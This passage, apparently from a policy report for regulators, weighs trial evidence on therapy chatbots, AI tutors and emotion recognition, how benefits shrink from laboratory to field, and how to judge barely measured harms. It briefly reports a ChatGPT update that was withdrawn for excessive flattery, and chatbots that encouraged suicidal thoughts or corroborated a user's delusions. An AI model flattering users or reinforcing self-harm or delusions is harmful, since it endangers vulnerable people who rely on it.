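The three reviews roughly agree on a small benefit for depression, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they partly count the same people. All ten trials pooled by Yuan's team are also among the 39 in the first row. The control groups in those ten trials mostly got books, usual care or a place on a waiting list. One trial included traditional cognitive behavioural therapy and found no significant difference between it and the chatbot alone, but the review counted only eight chatbot users from that trial, far too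 few to show that the two work equally well. In the generative review, the interval included zero when calculated by a stricter method, and the reviewers rated only two of the 20 trials as being at low risk of bias.

Some of the trials are tiny. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, another review, lists one that began with 22 people using the chatbot and 10 in the control group. The researchers could use the results of only 15 and 3 of them. With groups that small, the standard error is about 0.63 standard deviations, so only an effect above about 1.2 standard deviations would be statistically significant.

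For a chatbot aimed at people with depression, the company would rather quote the effect of 0.64 that Sohn's team found in those of the 39 trials with clinical groups. The effect was 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in everyone else. Sohn's team suggest that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average, may explain part of the gap. I doubt it explains much, because in a randomised trial the control group's scores drift back too.

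A bigger problem is that only two of the ten trials in clinical groups recruited people because they were depressed. One was the Therabot trial and the other had 17 teenagers. Several of the rest recruited people with physical illnesses such as diabetes, Parkinson's disease or irritable bowel syndrome. So for adults with depression, the 0.64 adds very little to the results of the Therabot trial.

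On this evidence, 0.34 is a reasonable figure for the invented chatbot under its trial conditions, though people using it at home may benefit less.

### Emotion and attention recognition

The evidence for software that infers emotions at school or work is weaker, and often isn't evidence of benefit at all. A camera that tells a teacher which pupils are confused can help pupils learn only if the software labels their expressions correctly, the expressions reflect what they feel, and the teacher does something useful with the information. An accuracy figure usually covers only the labelling.

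Even that figure may not carry over to a classroom. Most emotion classifiers are trained on people who were told which emotion to display, according to *A Case Study of Facial Emotion Classification Using Affdex*, which examines one commercial program. An actor's confused expression may look little like that of a confused 12-year-old who is trying to hide it.

Llurba and Palau (2024), in *Real-Time Emotion Recognition for Improving the Teaching–Learning Process*, reviewed uses of the technology with students and found that most led to significant improvements. They also warned that student privacy and students' need for support could block its adoption. Their stated aim was to present good examples and advice for applying them, so successes are probably over-represented. Scoping reviews like theirs map what researchers have tried and usually don't pool the results or weigh how reliable each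 study is. If the studies they reviewed were small, the exaggeration described above applies to those studies too.

*Decoding Social Cues*, a 2026 review of AI and emotional skills in school-aged children, uses a stricter standard for benefits. The reviewers did not accept software detecting an expression as evidence, by itself, that a child had become better at expressing emotions, or software detecting a negative emotion as evidence that the child could regulate it.

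People can easily judge an emotion recognition tool by its own scores. Suppose a school installs software that scores attention from faces, and the average score rises over a term. The pupils may be concentrating more, or they may have learned to face the camera. Telling these apart requires a measure that doesn't depend on the software, such as an exam set by somebody else.

A fair test would also need many classes. If one class of 30 has the software and another doesn't, any difference in results might be due to the teachers. Pupils in the same class also tend to have similar results because they share lessons and a neighbourhood. If the correlation between classmates' results is 0.15, a plausible value for schools, 60 pupils in two classes provide about as much information as 11 pupils picked separately.

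Safety at work is even harder to test. If 1% of workers have an accident each year and a tool halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 4,700 workers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring how often the software agrees with human labels is much cheaper, but high agreement doesn't show that anybody avoided an accident. Fatigue may be easier to test, since researchers can check a fatigue detector against reaction times. The EU's AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so its ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover drowsiness detectors for drivers or pilots.

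### The dispute over faces

Even perfect labelling would be of little use if faces don't show what people feel. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for a popular view that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl when they aren't angry, for instance when concentrating.

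In a hypothetical workplace of 1,000 people, 50 are angry at a given moment, and 15 of those are scowling. One in ten of the 950 who aren't angry, or 95 people, are scowling in concentration at a spreadsheet. Software that detects every scowl and treats it as anger would flag 110 people as angry and be right about 15 of them. It would also miss the 35 angry workers who aren't scowling. Better cameras wouldn't reduce these errors, because the software already identifies every scowl correctly.

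Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal. They agreed that six emotions with six standard faces explain only a fraction of how people express themselves, but argued that Barrett's team had therefore tested a poor theory, not the value of expressions in general. In their view, people express dozens of emotions, often blended, through face, voice and posture together. In 2021 Cowen and other colleagues used software to study six million videos from 144 countries and found 16 facial expressions that tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the software had learned its categories from human raters, so the study is better evidence of how people would label a face than of what the person on film felt.

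This dispute is still open, but a regulator can judge most products before it is settled. Neither side supports a program that sorts still images of faces into six emotions. The maker of a richer system that uses voice, posture and context could cite Cowen's work, but would still have to show that pupils learn more or workers get hurt less.

### A checklist

An official with an hour to spend on a small study could ask these questions:

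1. How big did the effect have to be to reach significance? For two equal groups, divide 2.8 by the square root of the number of people in each. If the reported effect is only a little above the answer, the true one is probably well below it.
2. Which outcome did the researchers register in advance, and is it the one in the headline?
3. How many other trials of this product did the company start?
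4. What did the control group get, and is that what users would have without the product? ChatGPT, which *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* used as a comparison, is a likely alternative.
5. Does the headline compare the two groups, or does it compare users with themselves before they started?
6. Who designed the measure, who filled it in, and did that person know who had the product?
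7. How many people were left in each group at the end?
8. Did anyone measure what the product is for, such as learning or fewer accidents, or only whether the software labels things correctly?
9. What is left of the effect after shrinkage, with a prior that the authority chose before it saw the result?

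## Estimating how much of a laboratory benefit reaches the field

The estimate of 0.34 is for volunteers in a trial, but a state that permits the hypothetical chatbot needs to know how much it will help customers. The *transfer discount* is the share of a laboratory benefit that the regulator expects to disappear in the field. For a tool that improves scores by 0.40 in the laboratory and 0.30 in ordinary use, the discount is 25%. It can be negative, because some tools work better in the field than in the laboratory.

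Few researchers have tested the same chatbot in both the laboratory and the field, so a regulator has to start from psychology, government and education, where people have compared the two settings for longer.

### Psychology: no average loss, but a wide spread

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, searched more than 1,100 papers and found 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) with separate averages for laboratory studies and for studies in the field or in more realistic conditions. These contained 217 pairs of averages on topics from leadership to aggression. Leaving out one extreme pair, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, so topics with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field.

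A high correlation between laboratory and field effects doesn't rule out a large loss. If every field effect were a tenth of the laboratory effect, the correlation would be 1. Mitchell therefore also compared the sizes of the effects, expressing each as a correlation coefficient. The average was 0.17 in both settings, so there was no loss on average. But the difference between the laboratory and field effects in a pair had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect, and 14% of the effects reversed direction in the field.

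The agreement varied a lot by subfield and by the size of the laboratory effect:

| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Reversed in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial–organisational psychology (people at work) | 72 | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26.3% |
| Small effects, all subfields | 112 | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium effects, all subfields | 66 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
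| Large effects, all subfields | 38 | 0.83 | 2.6% |

Clinical psychology, the subfield closest to a therapy chatbot, did well, with a correlation of 0.84, but only 19 pairs support that figure.

An effect size of 0.34 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, so the invented chatbot's effect would be average for Mitchell's collection. If the spread in that collection is any guide, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the chatbot's effect in the field lies between zero and 0.75. Its laboratory effect would also count as small, and more than a fifth of the small effects in the collection reversed direction in the field. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since a true effect near zero can easily come out slightly positive in one set of studies and slightly negative in another.

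Collections like this may overstate how well laboratory results predict field results, because people rarely fund a field study of an idea that did badly in the laboratory. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a similar correlation of 0.73 in recent social science, but they warn that the ad hoc way researchers assemble such pairs may distort it. Mitchell's pairs also compare averages over many studies, while the state has one trial of 60 people.

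### Nudges: separating selection from transfer

A *nudge* is an attempt to change people's behaviour without banning anything or paying them, such as a reminder letter about a vaccination. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for US federal and local government. The nudges in the journals increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges increased it by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

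DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the journals' trials and the units' trials to selective publication, so it would be a mistake for a regulator to conclude that 84% of a laboratory benefit is lost in the field. In their 2020 working paper, the median nudge trial in the journals had 484 participants, against 10,006 for the units, so the journals' trials could reliably detect only large effects, of about 6 percentage points or more. They also estimate that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten of the trials that found nothing significant, whereas the units had records of every trial they ran.

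The transfer discount depends on the rest of the gap. The whole gap is 7.3 points, and subtracting 70% of it (5.1 points) from 8.7 leaves about 3.6 points as the real effect of the academics' nudges. The units achieved 1.4 points, or about 40% of that, so the discount would be about 60%. The working paper's own estimate of the real effect was 3.2 points, which gives a discount of 56%. But that estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true discount could be anything from zero to about 80%.

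The remaining loss partly reflects differences between the nudges themselves. The academics met people in person more often, while the units mostly sent letters and emails under stricter institutional limits. A chatbot's benefit would shrink in a similar way if the research team phoned participants who stopped using it but the company only sent its customers a notification.

### Education, and why effects fall at scale

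Small trials in education also report larger effects than big ones. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of preschool, reading, maths and science programmes, and effects were roughly twice as large in the small trials. They were also about twice as large when the experimenters had written the test themselves. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covered 141 large trials that together included more than a million pupils, and the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. Part of the difference between small and large trials must again be selection, but nobody has separated it from the other causes as neatly as DellaVigna and Linos did for nudges.

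The economist John List calls the fall in an effect when a programme grows a "voltage drop". In *What Can We Learn from Experiments?* (2017), Omar Al-Ubaydli, List and Dana Suskind describe three threats to scaling up a result. The original result may be a false positive, the participants may be unusual, or a larger programme may not be able to reproduce the original situation. List's book *The Voltage Effect* (2022) adds side effects on other people and costs that rise with scale. Shrinkage corrects for false positives, at least on average, but not for the other threats.

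In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) compared schools that hired an extra teacher through an international charity with schools that hired one through the government, on identical fixed-term contracts. Pupils' test scores rose only in the schools where the charity ran the scheme. A clinic that copies a chatbot trial without the trial's staff likewise risks losing the benefit.

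### Capable models and the people who use them

One of the best-known failures of medical AI in the field is a model that warns hospital staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells hospital record software, supplied the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Their main measure was the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong's team found 63%. Random guessing would score 50%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

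Epic's software was of an older kind, and its predictions were worse than reported. Even when today's chatbots make excellent predictions, the benefit can disappear. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and were asked what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some participants had help from one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others could use whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

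The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using the models, and chose what to do about equally well.

The transcripts show where the benefit was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants then missed the relevant condition in about half of the cases where a model had mentioned one. The models typically suggested about two conditions, a third of which were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two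 users who described symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words got opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean's study was still a controlled one, with healthy people playing patients. Someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the written description doesn't cover, and will probably read the chatbot's advice more carefully. The three models are also old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Bean's team also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than real people and only weakly predicted how real people would do, so a company that has tested its chatbot only on simulated patients has little evidence that the benefits will carry over to real ones.

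Exam questions leave out a step because somebody has already sorted the symptoms into a clinical description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing step the "preformulation gap". People with depression face the same step when they have to tell a chatbot what is wrong.

### Field trials of AI tutors

Education has the best field evidence on generative AI so far. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms. Instructors built their own tools, such as practice tutors, simulated clients, and coaches that ask questions instead of giving answers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later, and measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams that students took without AI. Scores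 rose by 0.26 standard deviations when classes were weighted equally and by 0.32 when students were weighted equally.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a similar gain from a short controlled experiment, in which a single session with AI access raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations. So a regulator who had halved the laboratory figure for tutoring would have underestimated the benefit in these classes.

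But the field result may not carry over to other classes. The instructors chose their own tools and had technical support from the researchers, and a university that forced one product on reluctant staff might see much less benefit. The intervals are also wide, from 0.02 to 0.51 for the class figure. Earlier trials in which researchers chose the AI for students went badly. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 during maths practice. With an ordinary chat interface, the students did 48% better on the practice problems and then 17% worse on an exam taken without the AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

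A regulator who measured students' work while the AI was switched on would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Students' opinions are not a much better guide. In the trial by Li and colleagues, students who said the AI tools improved their experience outnumbered those who said the tools worsened it by 16 to 1, but students' course ratings didn't improve.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring in preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. The researchers counted any difference smaller than 0.25 standard deviations as equivalence, a margin nearly as large as the whole benefit that Li's team found in the field.

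### Field trials of mental health apps

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested the app Mindsurf on 1,964 women in Mexico with mild to severe distress. The app combines an AI chatbot trained on cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. Half the women got it free for three or six months, and the others got it after six months. Over the six months, the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. This is close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found in much shorter and smaller trials of generative chatbots, so there is little sign that the benefit shrank in the field.

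In the other large trial, by contrast, the maternal health chatbot that Yesil describes had no clear effect on depression or anxiety after a year and made no significant difference to emergency visits, postpartum check-ups or sleep.

The Mexican trial chose women who were distressed, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show that a general figure for "mental health chatbots" would be of little use to a regulator. The Mexican trial also has the usual weaknesses, since the women rated themselves and those without the app knew they would get it later.

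### Why the benefit changes

The people in a trial may differ from those who later use the product. Of the 825,727 people who saw the Mexican team's advertisements, 31,259 clicked, and 1,964 took part after passing a screening test, filling in a survey and signing a pledge to stay. They were probably more motivated than people who download an app on impulse and forget about it. A company will also sell to people whom a trial would have turned away. Sohn's team found almost no effect of chatbots on people without symptoms, so if half of the hypothetical chatbot's customers had no symptoms, its average effect would fall by nearly half even if the chatbot stayed the same.

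The evidence on emotion recognition in schools has a similar problem. *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* (Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 studies of students learning with software, 17 in classrooms and 22 in laboratories. The setting made no notable difference for boredom, frustration or engagement, but it did for confusion, where seven of the eight results linking more confusion to worse learning came from classrooms. The laboratory sessions often lasted 30 to 45 minutes and the participants were university students, who may be able to sort out a brief confusion themselves. A 12-year-old who is lost for weeks may not be able to. Even if a developer has shown in a laboratory that its software detects confusion, a school still doesn't know whether a given alert means that a pupil needs help or is about to work it out.

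A tool's accuracy alone is a poor forecast of what it does for patients, because staff may ignore the tool or trust it too much, and both errors can occur in the same hospital. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists using AI were no better at reading chest X-rays than radiologists without it, and worse than the AI alone. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite error in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The inexperienced ones were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong.

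*Novelty wearing off.* In the Mexican trial, 82% of the women with the app used it in the first week, 36% were still using it after two months, and fewer than 10% after six. Total use averaged about four hours. The benefit lasted even though use fell. When Angelucci and colleagues extended access from three to six months for some women, use rose by 39% but mental health didn't improve further. They think the women had learned habits, such as a better sleep routine, that they no longer needed the app for. Gains in learning may fade faster. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the gain from AI access was 7.2 percentage points on the day and 3.9 a week later, although the two figures are too imprecise to be sure there was a decline.

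*Changed behaviour under monitoring* is one of List's threats, because people do more of what they know somebody is watching. Therabot's users got prompts to use it for the first four weeks and spent an average of six hours with it, as much as eight therapy sessions, according to Dartmouth. The researchers also checked the conversations to make sure the chatbot followed good practice. A commercial version might send the same prompts, but its maker would have to pay somebody to keep reading the conversations, and that cost grows with every customer.

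*Product updates.* In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering, which could be dangerous in a therapy chatbot. A trial of the version before or after that update would have missed the problem. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that teachers run small randomised trials repeatedly as a product changes, and pool the results. Its first trial, of a platform for GCSE science (the exams that pupils in England take at about 16), found a benefit on written answers. The company behind the platform paid for the trial, many pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short. The proposal is good only if the company has to report every trial. Otherwise, the company could easily publish only the favourable results, and that kind of selection inflated the published effects of nudges.

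### When the field effect is larger

All five mechanisms can also work in a product's favour. Updates usually improve a model, hospital staff may learn when to overrule a tool, and a customer who chose a chatbot may be more motivated than a volunteer who took part for the money. The average loss from laboratory to field in Mitchell's collection was close to zero, so many of its field effects must have been larger than the corresponding laboratory effects.

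A laboratory test can also make a product look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that newer models were better at judging how urgently somebody needs care when cases were written the way patients write than when the same cases were in exam format. An official who had seen only the exam results would have underestimated the models.

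Short trials miss benefits that take time or that appear in outcomes they don't measure. The women with the Mexican app were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, though many critics of such apps expect the reverse. They also missed less work. A four-week trial with only a depression questionnaire would not have recorded either effect.

### Setting a discount

There is no standard method for setting a transfer discount. A workable procedure could go like this:

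1. Correct the laboratory result for chance and selection first. The 84% gap between the two sets of nudges is mostly selection, so a regulator who shrinks a result and then takes off another 84% is counting the same error twice.
2. Look for field trials of similar products with similar users, and give them more weight than any general rule. The Mexican trial is more informative about an app for depressed adults than all of Mitchell's pairs.
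3. Where there are few, take a starting range from other fields. Psychology suggests no loss on average, and nudges and education suggest a loss of about half.
4. List the differences between the trial and the planned use: who the users are, who reminds them, who supervises, how long it lasts and which version they get. The company can often supply evidence on these, such as how long its existing customers keep using the product.
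5. Adjust the starting figure once for the whole list. Taking off 20% for each of the five mechanisms looks modest, but it leaves only 33% of the benefit (0.8 multiplied by itself five times), and the mechanisms overlap. People who lose interest quickly are often the same people who would never have volunteered for a trial.
6. Ask people who have run such programmes. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the units' average result, which was 1.4 points, the median forecast was 4 points, while people who worked on nudges for a living said 1.95. Experts aren't always too hopeful, though. They underestimated the effect of the Mexican app.
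7. Work out whether the decision changes anywhere within the range. If it doesn't, there is no need to argue about the exact figure.

The regulator should write down the starting range before it reads any application, for the same reason it should fix its prior in advance.

### From 0.34 to 0.17

Discounting the invented chatbot's effect by half reduces it from 0.34 to 0.17. On the trial's questionnaire, the chatbot's users would score a little under one point better than people without it.

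An effect this small is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of size d, a trial with two equal groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people in each. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that makes the trial succeed four times in five. For an effect of 0.17, this comes to about 540 per group. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the size of the trial. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the company would have to recruit about 680 per group.

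| Transfer discount | Effect in the field | Points on the questionnaire | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25% (works better in the field) | 0.43 | 2.1 | 90 |
| 0% | 0.34 | 1.7 | 140 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 1.3 | 240 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.9 | 540 |
| 75% | 0.09 | 0.4 | 2,200 |

The comparison with a human therapist changes too. With an effect of 0.17, the chatbot benefits its users on average only if fewer than 21% of them would otherwise have seen a therapist whose help is worth 0.80. But if the 0.80 also comes from trials, it needs its own discount, or the comparison will be biased towards the therapist. Halving it as well, to 0.40, raises the break-even share to about 43%.

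The evidence for a discount of one half is weak. It comes from letters about vaccinations and savings plans and from school programmes, and no study of therapy chatbots directly supports it. It would be reasonable for the company to cite Mexico and argue for a discount near zero, or for a critic to cite the maternal health chatbot and argue for nearly 100%. The starting figure of 0.34 is also uncertain. Halving its 95% range gives anything from about zero to 0.37, before allowing for any doubt about the discount. The figure of 0.17 is useful for planning a trial and for checking whether a decision is sensitive to the benefit, but a state would mislead people by presenting it as a finding in a decision.

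The trial that could replace the guess is feasible. The Mexican team had about 980 women in each group, nearly twice as many as a trial of the hypothetical chatbot would need, and ran the experiment in nine months.

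## Judging harms that have hardly been measured

The estimate of 0.17 for the invented chatbot's benefit is shaky, but it starts from a measurement. The company's only evidence about harm is that its researchers recorded nothing serious among the 30 people who used the chatbot. A chatbot that seriously harms one user in ten could produce the same result.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a share *p* of its users. The chance that one user is unharmed is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* users in a trial are unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a trial finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is the *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

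If none of 30 users is harmed, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3/30, or 10%. The exact answer is 9.5%, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples larger than 30. With 1,000 users and no harm, the limit is 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 people harmed per million users. In the table, 540 is the number of chatbot users in the field trial that could detect a benefit of 0.17.

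| Users, none harmed | Upper limit on the rate | Per million users | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | 97% |
| 540 | 0.56% | 5,600 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | almost zero |

The upper limit is the worst case that a tiny trial fails to exclude, not an estimate of the actual harm. A critic who said the chatbot "could harm 100,000 people per million" would be quoting that worst case, and the same trial is just as compatible with no harm at all.

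Researchers use the rule of three to plan safety studies of medicines. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes one such study, of an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems among such patients, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

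A therapy chatbot needs a comparison group for the same reason, since some people with depression get worse with or without treatment. If 10% of untreated people deteriorated during the trial and the chatbot doubled that to 20%, a trial with 30 people per group would miss the difference at least four times in five. A trial would need about 200 people per group to detect it four times in five. The company's trial could therefore miss a common harm as well as a rare one.

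### Whether anybody looked

The rule of three assumes that researchers would have noticed any harm that occurred, but often they don't describe checking for harms. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of digital self-help for young people. Only 12 described how the researchers checked for adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Only 8 reported adverse events as an outcome. One of the studies that did neither was a 148-person trial of an AI chatbot for young adults with depression.

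The evidence on harms is similar for chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, no study reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but many didn't report on adverse events at all. Researchers also have to judge whether an event is directly attributable to a chatbot, and they are usually judging their own product. Incomplete reporting of harms has been a problem in medicine for decades. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, which found that 27% of the reports gave no information on severe adverse events.

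Some harms also take longer to develop than a trial lasts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and others who sleep badly or withdraw from people even though the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. A trial of a few weeks might catch the start of such a decline in one or two people and record it as bad sleep. Supervision also hides harms, so finding none in a trial like Therabot's would be weak evidence that a product is safe when nobody checks its conversations.

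### Incident databases, lawsuits and complaints

Outside trials, the most convenient source of evidence is an incident database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. The European Commission used one in its 2026 review of the AI Act. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that raw counts mislead because they depend on how readily people report incidents, how many people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. A count may double because any one of these has doubled.

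Researchers tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The software they used to read the entries estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Presumably the composite stories account for nearly all of that range, so a regulator who compared it with the two cases from 2024 would see a large increase that came mostly from how the entries were written.

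Press coverage determines which harms enter AI incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a small firm's therapy chatbot could hurt people for years without appearing in them. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, sudden and alarming events are recorded, while slow harms such as dependency rarely produce anything to report. Its data include no accounts from the children themselves. The bias can also change over time, because public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity reduces it as journalists stop covering routine failures (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026).

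Lawsuits give more detail about fewer people. Tech Justice Law, a US legal group, announced three new cases against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. These are allegations until a court rules on them. The number of cases depends on lawyers as well as on harm, since a successful case encourages others. But unlike a database or survey, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents, from which a regulator can learn how a chatbot fails, but not how often.

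In doctors' case reports, by contrast, a clinician has examined the patient, but the cause may still be unclear. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot had influenced the patient's behaviour and deterioration but was not the primary cause of the psychosis.

Complaints to a regulator don't show how many people had no complaint, and most people who are hurt never report it. For similar reports about drugs, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* advises comparing the number of reported cases with the number expected by chance, then repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases to allow for under-reporting.

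Suppose a million people use the invented chatbot for a year, and one in 1,000 people like them would go to hospital for self-harm in that time without it. The state would then expect 1,000 cases if the chatbot had no effect. If it receives 200 reports and treats them as the full count, the chatbot appears to lower the risk. If only one in ten cases gets reported, the 200 reports represent 2,000 cases, and the chatbot appears to double the risk. The state can't tell from the reports which is right until somebody finds out what share of cases gets reported.

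### Distress among users and harm to users

Companies know how many people use the product, which complaints and databases don't show, but they rarely publish the number in a useful form. Bommasani and colleagues cite a transparency index on which the main developers scored 15% on average for disclosing the downstream impact of their models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively.

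Those are large numbers of people in distress, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In any week, some of 800 million people would be suicidal even if chatbots didn't exist. The figures are also uncertain, because the company's software has to find rare cases among many ordinary ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that wrongly flags only one healthy person in 1,000 would flag about ten healthy people for every sick one.

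To estimate harm from data on distress, a regulator needs to know how many distressed users the chatbot makes worse. At the rate OpenAI reported, a million weekly users would include about 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning. If the chatbot makes things worse for 1% of them, it harms 15 people, and if it does so for 20%, it harms 300. It might also help some, for example by referring them to a crisis line at night. Nobody has published the share it harms or the share it helps.

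The company did grade the chatbot's replies in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated model complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. These scores are useful for comparing versions, but they don't measure what happened to users afterwards. Clinicians who graded such replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

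Independent research also leaves these harms largely unmeasured. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles. When researchers pose as users in crisis, chatbots' replies often fall short of clinical standards. Real users may ignore a bad reply, or they may fare worse than the tests suggest, because replies deteriorate over long chats and researchers usually start new ones.

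The evidence also varies by type of harm. Experiments support the claim that people who hand mental work to a chatbot do worse when they later do it themselves. Research on emotional dependence is mostly correlational. Of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots' replies to invented users.

Poor mental health can easily be mistaken for an effect of chatbot use when it is the cause. Diel and colleagues cite a longitudinal study in which poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse. Drug researchers call this problem *confounding by indication*. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of antidepressants, which can appear to cause suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe them to people with severe depression. Similarly, people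 turn to therapy chatbots because they are depressed.

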